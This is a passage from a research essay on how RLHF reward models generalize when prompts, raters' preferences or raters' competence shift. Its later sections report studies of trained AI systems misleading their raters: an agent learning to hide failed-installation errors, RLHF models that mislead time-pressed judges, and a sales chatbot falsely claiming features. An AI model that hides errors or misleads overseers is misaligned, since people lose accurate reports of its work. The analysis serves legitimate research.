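A smaller experiment shows why wording matters more to implicit models. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer responses that agree with a statement, such as "the answer is yes", over ones that disagree. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On rewordings such as "certainly" and "nope", the explicit models stayed perfect, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. An explicit model scores an internal representation of the text, in which similar meanings tend to lie close together. An implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of particular words, and raising the score of one response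 can lower the score of another that means the same but shares few words with it. The labels are not in dispute here, because "certainly" agrees with a statement as much as "yes" does.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The math and code pairs come from other datasets, where the preferred response is the correct one, whereas the training labels came from GPT-4's ratings. So the labeling rule may have changed along with the subject. The implicit models' lead comes from RewardBench, where they scored 73.7% on math against 51.3% for explicit models, and 83.0% on code against 75.4%. On a separate math dataset, both types scored about 59%. The RewardBench math pairs are the ones with boxed answers, so some of the lead may reflect a preference for boxed answers.

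### New text with new labels from the same source

Another way to hold the labeling rule fixed is to have the same raters label the new text. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this separately for prompts and responses in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. To change the prompts, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles that the same labelers had compared. To change the responses, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and had two versions of Llama 3 write new answers to its test prompts. GPT-4, which had labeled the original data, labeled the new pairs by the same protocol.

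Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones after both changes. In the team's wider set of tests, implicit models trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. Most of these tests moved between whole datasets and so were compound shifts. The figures are gaps between the two types on the same new data, not the accuracy that either type lost by moving to it.

The difference affected training. Lin and colleagues put a small language model through two further rounds of DPO, using the explicit reward model to choose the preferred responses in one run and the implicit one in the other. The starting model won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 on a standard benchmark. The explicit reward model raised this to 13.9%, and the implicit one to 11.1%. The prompts and the language model both changed during these rounds, so the reward models were scoring new text, and the one that generalized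 better to new text in the tests also produced the better language model.

### How much the choice of raters matters

The case for fixed labels would be weak if accuracy collapsed whenever different people did the rating. The main evidence that it doesn't is the five-group experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, in which reward models were 72.4% accurate for labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% accurate for those in the group left out. (An appendix attaches the two figures to the opposite groups, but the main text describes a small decrease for new labelers, which is also the more plausible reading.)

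The loss of 2.8 points is less than half of what LeVine and colleagues' reward model lost when they translated the responses. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and tasks, but it suggests that unfamiliar text is a greater risk than unfamiliar raters for a developer who hires more people from the same pool.

The five-group test provides little evidence about raters from outside that pool. All five groups came from the same team of contractors, whom OpenAI had selected partly because they agreed with its researchers on which responses were better and which were sensitive. They worked from the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Each of these measures makes raters more alike, so a test that divides such a team into fifths will show less variation than exists among the people who eventually use the product.

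OpenAI also hired labelers who had not gone through the screening, and they preferred the new language model to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. But the language models being compared differed greatly in quality. In the main evaluation, the largest new model beat GPT-3 85% of the time, and people who disagree about many close calls can still agree when one model is so clearly preferred. The team did not report how accurately its reward model predicted the unscreened labelers' choices.

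The five-group experiment also doesn't show how many labels a new group would reverse. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so the groups mostly judged different pairs. In the notation used earlier, a loss of 2.8 points means that 2c − f is 0.028. This is true if new raters reverse 3% of the labels and the model had predicted nearly all of those correctly, but also if they reverse 30% and the model had predicted slightly more than half of those correctly. The experiment supports the claim that accuracy carries over to similar raters, which is weaker than the claim that the labeling rule does.

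### Whether old labels fit altered text

A fixed-label test also assumes that the original label is still right for the altered text. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that this is unclear for their most heavily corrupted examples. In one example with 75% corruption, the words "waxflower" and "keratitis" appear in a question about whether a relationship can be fixed. Two responses corrupted this heavily may be equally worthless, even if one was originally better.

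Suppose corruption leaves a clear winner in 40% of pairs and makes the two responses equally good in the rest. A perfect reward model would match the old labels on those 40% and on half of the other 60%, so its accuracy would be 70%. A developer who saw accuracy fall to 70% might conclude that the model was fragile, when no model could have done better. LeVine and colleagues observed that confidence fell under heavy corruption, which may have been the right response to pairs in which neither text was better any longer.

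Milder changes carry less risk, and researchers can check them. Razin and colleagues read 40 of their paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning. The exception answered a question with a single correct answer, such as a country's name, so rewording it made it wrong. They also had GPT-5 mini check all 400, and it flagged nine. Even if those nine fell in nine different pairs, they could affect only 4.5% of the 200 labels and so change accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The explicit models lost 6.5 points on the paraphrased pairs, so if the check was reliable, faulty paraphrases cannot account for the whole loss.

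However, a paraphrase can keep a response's meaning and still change which response raters prefer. GPT-4.1 wrote all the paraphrases. If a response originally lost because its prose was clumsy, GPT-4.1 may have fixed the prose, and a rater who saw the new pair might call it a tie or prefer that response. Razin and colleagues checked only whether the meaning was the same, so they would not have caught this. Having raters judge a sample of the rewritten pairs would reveal such changes.

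Wu and colleagues partly avoid the problem by comparing which response scores higher and ignoring changes in the scores themselves. Putting quotation marks around a response arguably makes it worse, so a lower score could be justified, but if both responses get them, the better one should still score higher. This reasoning works when an alteration affects both responses equally, which a random one may not. Deleting one word from each response is usually harmless, but deleting "not" can turn good advice into bad advice. The team warns that its more natural alterations, such as typos and repeated translation, do not always preserve meaning.

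Fresh labels from the same source, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments, remove the need to carry over old ones, but they bring a different difficulty because the same people may look for different things in different texts. A labeler might want a summary of a Reddit post to capture the writer's predicament, and a summary of a news article to put the main facts first. This would not count as preference shift, because the labeling rule P(s | x, v) depends on the prompt x, so the same rule can favor different qualities in different kinds of text.

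A drop in accuracy can have more than one cause even when the labeling rule is fixed. The reward model may process news articles poorly, or it may process them well but score their summaries by standards it learned from Reddit. Training on paraphrases might help with the first problem, but the second requires comparisons of news summaries. Using the same raters also does not guarantee the same rule. The rule could have changed if the labelers had different instructions for the news articles, or if OpenAI had updated GPT-4 between the two rounds of labeling.

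## The case for testing changes in what people prefer

A reward model can predict its raters' choices accurately and still mispredict the choices of the people who use the product. According to the survey of preference datasets in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, released in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, all in English. Researchers were still training reward models on it in 2026. There were few raters, they differed from most users, and they made their choices years ago, so a developer has little reason to assume that users would choose the same way. A test with fixed labels cannot check this assumption, because all its labels come from the raters.

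*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a simple case in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. A reward model that estimates this split perfectly will score the direct answer higher, so best-of-N sampling will return it every time, and 40% of users will always get the answer they like less. The paper argues that no method of averaging preferences avoids a value choice of this kind. The problem arises even when users' preferences match the raters'. If 70% of a product's users wanted caveats instead, the same reward model would be right only 30% of the time.

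Users might choose differently from raters because they come from another population or because an individual user's preferences differ from the average. Tastes may also have changed since the data was labeled, or the raters may have been tired or distressed at the time.

### Different populations

Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked a favorite from four responses to each. Three covered a range of values, such as traditional, secular and a balance of the two, and the fourth was an ordinary response from Llama 3.3. Everyone who read a prompt in the same language chose from the same texts, so differences in their choices cannot come from the inputs.

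In every country, people's choices spread widely across the two main value dimensions. Part of that spread is probably chance, because each person's score on a dimension averages about seven choices at most. Even if people picked at random among the three value-coded responses, their scores would spread around the middle of the 0-to-1 scale with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The averages are more reliable. People's scores centered on the balanced response, while almost all of the 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the region that the models' scores covered.

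When a model's responses to a prompt are similar, raters can't express some of their preferences by choosing between them. When a model was prompted normally, only 15% of its sets of four responses included one that expressed traditional values, so raters who would prefer a traditional answer could rarely choose one. Asking for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. A developer who shows old response pairs to new raters will therefore miss some differences between the new raters and the original ones, because the pairs don't include the responses they would disagree about.

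People's judgments also differ with expertise. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers annotated the same supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a response dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The annotators were judging tone rather than choosing between responses, but a crowdworker who finds a dismissive response sympathetic might well prefer it.

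Lay raters who disagree with experts may be misjudging the responses rather than wanting something different. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers rated short answers with several major factual errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (Elo ratings of 955 and 963), while experts caught most of the errors. Replacing crowdworkers with experts would change the labeling rule even if both groups wanted accurate answers equally.

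### Reward models and opinion surveys

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven public reward models to find out whose opinions they reflect. One source of human opinions was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups of Americans. Another was PRISM, in which 1,500 people from around the world talked to language models and rated their responses.

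For each question, the reward model scored every possible answer. Elle turned the scores into percentages with a softmax, which extends the sigmoid to more than two options, and compared them with the percentage of people in a group who gave each answer. To measure alignment on a question, Elle divided the distance between the two sets of percentages by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from one. The overall alignment is the average over questions, so a perfect match on every question scores 1.

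On PRISM, the models' alignment with respondents overall ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The choice of model affected alignment more than the choice of group did, but the order of the groups by alignment was fairly consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models matched Southerners with less formal education best.

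The alignment figures depend partly on how far apart a model's scores are. Suppose a question has two answers and 60% of people choose the first. A model that scores the answers 3 and 0 gives the first a 95% probability of being chosen, for an alignment of 0.65. A model that scores them 0 and 0.1 ranks the less popular answer higher but gives the first a probability of 47.5%, for an alignment of 0.88. A model can therefore get a high figure while hardly distinguishing between answers, and the gap between 0.732 and 0.930 may be weak evidence of which model better matches people's choices.

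Nearly equal scores could also explain part of the consistent ordering, because a model that produces them is closest to groups whose members are evenly divided. People who chose "Other" as their political party, presumably a mixed group, ranked well, and people with more extreme ideologies ranked badly. Ranking the groups against a hypothetical model that scored every answer equally would provide a baseline for how much of the ordering arises this way.

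Elle also tried to steer the models by putting a group's identity in the prompt as a short biography, an instruction to answer like a member of the group, or a survey question with the answer filled in. The effects were very small (effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15), and most models matched the groups better without steering. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, from models that are now old. If newer models behave the same way, a developer whose users differ from the raters cannot fix the problem by describing the users to the reward model.

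Survey answers don't directly show which assistant responses people prefer. Someone who believes that a more diverse population is good for the country may still want an assistant to present both sides. Survey questions also differ from the prompts in preference datasets, and the respondents are not the original raters, so a poor match results from a compound shift. PRISM contains conversations with language models, but Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that each conversation had only one participant, so different groups judged different responses. Elle's results are a good reason to ask people from poorly matched groups to compare pairs of responses, but they don't establish that those people would choose differently from the raters.

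### One user at a time

A reward model that suits a population on average may still fail an individual. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that each come with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human checkers gave both high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. When scored against the asker's list, the responses that followed it averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and those that avoided it averaged about 1.5.

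The highest accuracy any reward model reached in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the responses. By default, the reward models received no information about the user, so they could do better than chance only because individual preferences overlap with general ones, and perhaps because the rejected responses were slightly worse overall, scoring about 4.4 for helpfulness against 4.9 for the chosen ones. Their accuracy therefore measures how well general preferences predict an individual's. Adding the user's history to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Models designed for personalization reached 67.6% at best, though they had little to learn from because the benchmark has only one question per user.

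Ma and colleagues also found that scores on their benchmark predicted how useful a reward model would be in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning better than scores on earlier personalized benchmarks did. They judged the resulting responses by the same kind of personal list, so the finding applies to products meant to satisfy individual users.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that gives the reward model prompts that indicate what the user wants. For each of its 1,097 instances, language models wrote four responses to one question, varying stylistic qualities such as formality, length and technicality. They then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. In an instance about the definition of armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition suits the short, formal response, while a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers suits the long, casual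 one.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best model on pairs ranked the suitable response higher 69.97% of the time. The best model at picking the suitable response out of all four was right 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When prompts were reworded, the best model on pairs ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings only 58% of the time. All the prompts and responses are synthetic and in English, and they cover only preferences about style.

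RMGAP changes the prompt, so it is a fixed-label test of how well a reward model applies a preference stated there. In preference shift, the prompt does not state the new preference, so the necklace question has the same wording when phone readers replace desktop readers. A perfect RMGAP score would help only if the developer found out what had changed and wrote it into the prompt.

### The same pairs at a later date

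*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to relabeling a preference dataset after several years. Fifty online participants judged pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, while Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its raters 63% of the time. A change in preferences since 2022 could produce this gap, but Wu's participants were also different people working on a different platform, and they may have been less careful. Relabeling by the original raters, or by new recruits from the same pool with the same instructions, would be better evidence of whether preferences changed over time.

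Trends in new labels are not good evidence of changing preferences either, because the responses change as well. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023). Over time, raters called one response "significantly better" less often, and said much more often that the difference was negligible or that they were unsure. Meta attributes this to each batch using responses from an improved model, which made it harder to choose between two good answers. That would be covariate shift. Mixing some of the first week's pairs into later batches would have shown whether the raters had changed too.

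People also change their minds about a response after using it. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) rated language models' responses immediately and again later, and they often revised their ratings, especially of accuracy and relevance, after acting on the advice. The revised ratings are closer to informed labels, and a reward model trained on first impressions would not reflect them.

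None of these studies measures how fast the labeling rule changes from year to year. Researchers who need a known amount of drift have had to simulate it, as in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024).

### Raters' state while labeling

The same person may choose differently when tired or upset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from reading a lot of distressing material, come to favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. A reward model trained on their choices would reward such responses.

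Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. Across the dataset, the probability of choosing it rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. If raters would otherwise have split evenly, they now choose the comforting response 53% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.12 higher.

State effects that vary independently around a stable preference are noise that averages out with more labels. But if one state is common for a long time and pushes choices in one direction, it creates a bias, and more labels only make the reward model's wrong estimate more precise. This can happen even if raters do not share an employer or a schedule. When they do share such conditions, each label also adds less information. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide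 as much information as about 48 independent raters. This correlation does not change the 3-point bias, but makes it harder to measure.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge a small bias. In the ideal case the paper analyzes, training multiplies the odds of the comforting response over the other one by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original language model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

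Testing the reward model on new labels from the same strained raters would not reveal the problem, because those labels have the same bias as the training labels. The raters' preferences differ from those of the users, most of whom have not spent the day reading about violence.

This is still a hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and little of it concerns people who compare responses. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) provides a hint from another task, in which three annotators labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and the annotators agreed with each other less in the later batches. Boredom or fatigue would explain both trends, although two of the three annotators account for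 most of the increase in long runs.

The hypothesis makes a testable prediction that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort will grow with exposure to distressing content. It becomes less likely if label patterns stay stable after researchers account for the prompt's topic, the language model's version and changes in instructions. Testing this requires either records of individual raters, which companies seldom release, or an experiment that puts raters under different conditions. The paper's proposed pilot study uses neither. It would measure how comforting the responses of three versions of a public language model are, and it could not trace any difference to the raters.

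### How much of the disagreement is noise

People often choose differently when they repeat the same comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but few people's tastes change in three days, so part of any measured difference between two groups or two dates will come from this inconsistency.

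Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers shows how much difference a change in preferences could make. It uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) defines the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and outside experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases. If the 9.2% figure is taken at face value, reversing that share of labels could move a reward model's accuracy from 80% to anywhere between 71% and 89%.

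But random disagreement alone could produce a figure that high. Suppose experts and crowdworkers have identical preferences, and each of them independently chooses response A with probability 0.8. Both experts then choose A with probability 0.64 and B with probability 0.04, and the same goes for the crowdworkers. Among pairs where each group agrees internally, the share with opposite winners is

2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² = 11%.

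Jha calls 9.2% a floor because pairs on which each group agrees internally are likely to be easier. It may be a floor for how often two small panels disagree, but not for how often experts and crowdworkers want different things. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, so noise could account for the 9.2%.

Reversals between experts' and crowdworkers' preferences mostly cancel out in averages, and the two groups ranked the six language models in MultiPref identically. However, Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, at least one would change places 86% of the time. Canceling does not help when a reward model scores a single pair of responses, but training averages over many labels, so random reversals harm the model less than consistent differences do.

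Wu's main experiment suggests that many raters are not strongly attached to their choices. On four of 20 trials, participants chose a response, then saw the other one presented as their choice and were asked to explain why it was better. They noticed the switch only 9% of the time. This is weaker evidence of noise than the repeated comparisons, because someone who misses a switch might still make the same choice if asked again.

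Other disagreements come from ambiguity, as with the underspecified prompts that Zhang and colleagues found. If a prompt says only "explain inflation", one rater may imagine a reader who wants two sentences, and another may imagine a student who needs a page. The raters might still agree about what each reader should get. Ambiguity can still lead to preference shift, for instance if next year's users mostly want two sentences.

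Reward models also seem to be least reliable where people can reasonably disagree. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of responses, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A public reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.802 when the question had one correct answer and at 0.572 when it had several. The average error also rose, from 0.16 to 0.26, so the lower correlation is not just a result of estimates clustering near an even split. The estimates are three people's guesses about what others would prefer, and a real poll might contradict them.

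Noise should push labels in no particular direction, so labels that consistently lean one way are better evidence that groups differ. Jha had three language models judge MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. However, the experts may have disagreed more among themselves, which would also lower their agreement with a judge. Accuracy fell only slightly in OpenAI's held-out labeler test, which suggests that consistent differences are modest among raters who were screened and instructed in the same way.

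If the example above had ten experts and ten crowdworkers per pair instead of two of each, the two groups' majorities would choose opposite winners in only about 1% of pairs, so a 9% reversal rate would be strong evidence of different preferences. Few datasets allow such a comparison. The one that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released comes closer than most, with at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts.

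## The case for treating answers raters cannot judge as a separate problem

If a reward model fails because users want something different from what the original raters wanted, new labels from those users will show the failure. New labels don't help if preferences haven't changed but people cannot tell which response satisfies them. A beginner and a mathematician may both want a correct proof. If the beginner cannot follow either of two proofs, the beginner's label will depend on something else, such as which one reads better, and so will any further labels from beginners.

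### Three rules for the same pair

For any prompt and pair of responses, we distinguish three probabilities. The rater's rule, written P(s | x, v) in earlier sections, is the probability that raters, with the knowledge and time they have, choose the first response. The informed rule is the probability that the same raters would choose that response if they had the relevant facts, skill and time. The learned rule is the probability that the reward model predicts.

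*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) makes nearly the same distinction between rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer truly wants, typically judged by experts without a time limit. The human reward comes from people working under time pressure, and the training reward is a less expensive approximation of the human reward.

The rater's rule and the informed rule can differ a lot on hard pairs, but they are nearly the same on easy ones. For example, if one answer gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 100°C and the other gives 80°C, more time and expertise would change few people's choices.

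The raters' labeling rule and the informed labeling rule both apply to every pair of responses, easy or hard. Moving from school algebra to research mathematics therefore changes the prompts and responses but neither rule. A developer who trains and tests on the same kind of label, whether raters' or informed, faces a covariate shift. A developer who trains on raters' labels and tests on informed ones has switched labeling rules, even though no one's preferences have changed.

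The earlier arithmetic for reversed labels also applies here, with f as the share of pairs on which the rater's label and the informed label differ. Suppose f is 1% on easy pairs and 40% on hard ones. A reward model that reproduced every rater's label would be 100% accurate on both when scored against raters' labels, but 99% accurate on easy pairs and 60% on hard ones when scored against informed labels.

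### A clear proof with a hidden error

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof and the reward model must compare two attempts. Proof A takes one page and is easy to read, but a step in the middle divides by a quantity that can be zero. Proof B is correct but takes four pages of tedious cases.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe the rater's mistake by representing what a person values as weights on features and separating the features a response has from those the person believes it has. One of their examples is a proof attempt whose correctness the person cannot determine.

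Let readability be worth 1 point and correctness 3. Proof A is readable but wrong, so it is worth 1. Proof B is correct but unreadable, so it is worth 3. A rater who cannot check either might think that A has a 90% chance of being correct, because it reads smoothly, and B a 50% chance. This rater values A at 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and B at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives:

| Rule | Score of A minus score of B | Probability of choosing A |
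|---|---|---|
| Rater's | 2.2 | 90% |
| Informed | −2.0 | 12% |
| Learned, after many labels on such pairs | about 2.2 | about 90% |

The weights are the same in the first two rows, so only the rater's beliefs about the proofs explain the difference.

On this pair, the reward model agrees with new labels from the same raters 90% of the time, which is as good as any model could do, and it is perfectly calibrated to those labels. It would agree with informed labels 12% of the time. Paraphrasing both proofs would not expose the problem, because the error would remain and the developer would reuse the old label. A test for preference shift would detect no shift, because equally inexpert new raters would also choose A 90% of the time.

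Even a test with informed labels can miss the problem if hard pairs are rare. Suppose hard pairs make up 10% of the test set, and informed labels agree with raters' labels on all easy pairs but differ on 40% of hard ones. The model matches raters' labels on 90% of easy pairs and 90% of hard pairs, and its errors are independent of where the labels differ. Measured against informed labels, its accuracy is 58% on hard pairs but 86.8% overall, only slightly below the 90% measured against raters' labels. If half of users' questions are hard, its accuracy in use will be 74%.

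The rule a reward model learns may differ from the rater's rule on hard pairs. For example, a reward model trained on easy proofs, where raters notice errors, might have learned to recognize correctness. Whether it could also recognize correctness in research proofs is an empirical question.

Language models already produce convincing but wrong proofs. First Proof tests AI systems on research-level mathematics. Scientific American reported that when the project's team tried language models on its ten problems, the models produced confident proofs for all of them, and two were correct. OpenAI (2026) published its own attempts that February and at first believed its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but withdrew that judgment after the organizers and other mathematicians commented.

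### An early warning from summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran into a similar problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early experiment in training language models on human comparisons. They hired labelers through Scale AI to choose the best of four texts, and called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels had trained it. Good results would show that the model had learned to satisfy those people, but not that their judgments captured what the developers cared about.

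The team also compared the labelers' choices with its own. Team members agreed with each other on about 60% of the four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the labelers on 46% of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and on 38% of choices about which continuation of a story was most positive. If the labelers had applied the team's standards as consistently as the team did, both of these figures would be close to 60%. Careless labeling or different standards could explain the shortfall.

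The results on summaries point to different standards. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers liked its summaries slightly less than those from a method that copies the first three sentences. The team's explanation was that copying is easy to check, so labelers who looked mainly for copying could work quickly. The instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying.

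Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since a fully informed labeler who cared most about accuracy might also have preferred the copies to the paraphrases. By the team's count, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model were accurate, while the paraphrasing models produced at most 20 accurate summaries out of 30. But a preference for accuracy does not explain why summaries written by people lost so badly, and the team concluded that labelers had not evaluated the quality it wanted the model to learn.

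### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may have all the necessary skill and still misjudge a response because part of it is out of sight. Software agents run commands and read web pages that users never see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze a person whose values never change but who sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The person rates the observation by averaging over the sequences of events s that might have produced it:

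rating(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s).

Here G(s) is the true value of a sequence to the person, and B(s | o) is the probability the person assigns to that sequence after seeing the observation. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if they were G.

In the paper's main example, an agent tries to install graphics software. If the installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 because it is harder to repair, and an untouched computer 0. A person who sees no message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure rates the log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. This is better than −5, so the person prefers the hidden failure even though it is worse, and training teaches the agent to hide errors. The person would prefer the visible failure only if they thought the chance of a hidden one was above 5/6.

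A rater's estimate of a 10% chance that an answer hides an error may have been accurate before training, but it becomes too low as the agent learns to hide errors. If the rater reasoned perfectly and always knew exactly how the agent behaved, the average rating would equal the average true value, but Lang and colleagues regard that case as unrealistic.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. Its counterpart is overjustification, in which an agent does worse work to look better. For example, if people suspect that a silent log means the agent skipped a step, the agent will learn to print long logs that nobody wants to read. Assuming that each sequence of events always produces the same observation, they prove that any behavior that gets the best possible ratings without being truly best must involve at least one of these failures, compared with any truly best behavior that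 gets lower ratings.

A developer who knows what people believe can correct for some of this, but not always all. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had set it to suppress errors. Suppose people think the two cases are equally likely and rate the log at 4. The true values could be 4 in both cases, or 0 without suppression and 8 with it. No number of comparisons could distinguish these possibilities, and a reward model that learned the second would reward the agent for suppressing errors.

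Standard training chose the wrong behavior in four small simulations. Taking beliefs into account produced the right behavior in three of them, but the paper attributes one of these successes to luck because the ratings had not determined the true values in that case.

Lang and Forré later worked out when ratings are enough. In the proof example, ratings of two easy proofs would be enough. Raters who can check them rate a readable, correct proof at 4 and a readable, wrong one at 1, so correctness must be worth 3. If people value correctness equally in research proofs, the same weight applies there. But the developer still has to know whether proof A is correct, which the raters could not tell. Lang and Forré propose using a language model's internal representations to identify such features, and leave testing this to others.

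### Whether training on approval misleads raters

In theory, training on approval can reward misleading answers, and several experiments have tested whether it does. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a language model's answers about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge its programs. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, but the outputs were barely more accurate. People's error rates in judging correctness rose by 7 to 16 points.

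In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the original paper's question-answering experiments. The reward model never saw the passage. The language model saw only the beginning, which left about 87% of the questions unanswerable. When they reran one setting with full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign of reward hacking.

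When they kept the newer model and their other changes but cut the text as before, accuracy stayed near chance, yet reward hacking still did not appear. The original result may therefore also depend on the language model or on those other changes.

The team did not repeat the human judgments, and it accepts that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told the team that they deliberately limited the information because real raters cannot check long documents either. On that reading, the study is evidence about what happens when neither the reward model nor the language model has the relevant text, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

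In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) deliberately withheld information from raters. Their chatbot advised customers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see, and customers rated the conversation before finding out how the purchase turned out. Training on these ratings raised satisfaction, but the average true benefit fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. One trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when none did. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome reduced the problem. A language model played the customers during training, but in an online study with real people, training on the later ratings also improved participants' true benefit and satisfaction.

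*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, but all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured became more common.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Developers often take informed labels from an expert's answer key. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *TheoPhysEval* that such keys can be wrong too. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Many contributors changed a problem from one of their recent papers so that nobody could look up the answer.

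OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions to those, and the model's answers were all right.

The original key recorded what experts concluded in the time they had, so it was closer to a rater's label than to an informed one. The experts looked again because a strong model disagreed with them. If the model had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

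Errors in an answer key lower the scores of the best models most. If the experts had left five of these errors uncorrected, Astra would have scored 44 instead of 49, while a model that could solve only two of the five problems would have lost two points. Likewise, if 10% of a test's reference labels are wrong, a reward model that always gives the informed label will score 90%, and one that shares the experts' misconceptions may score higher.

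Graders of proofs make similar mistakes. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several people graded the answers to 43 questions. Some of the people who graded second marked a solution wrong because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), AI judges and human graders disagreed on 121 of 1,000 proofs. Another model reviewed 40 of these cases blind and agreed with the AI judges in 18. According to the paper, this does not show that the human graders were wrong, only that most of the disagreements were not obvious mistakes by the AI judges.

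### Whether assistance keeps raters competent

If AI tools can point out errors, raters' labels may stay close to informed labels, and ordinary tests may be enough. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues supports this reply, since training improved accuracy once the reward model was given the passage.

Tools for checking proofs have also improved. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested one on 16 research-level proofs in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. The tool found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a baseline, and 77% of the errors it reported matched the mathematicians' findings. A rater who relied on this tool would still miss an error like the one in proof A about a third of the time, or more often if convincing errors are harder to find.

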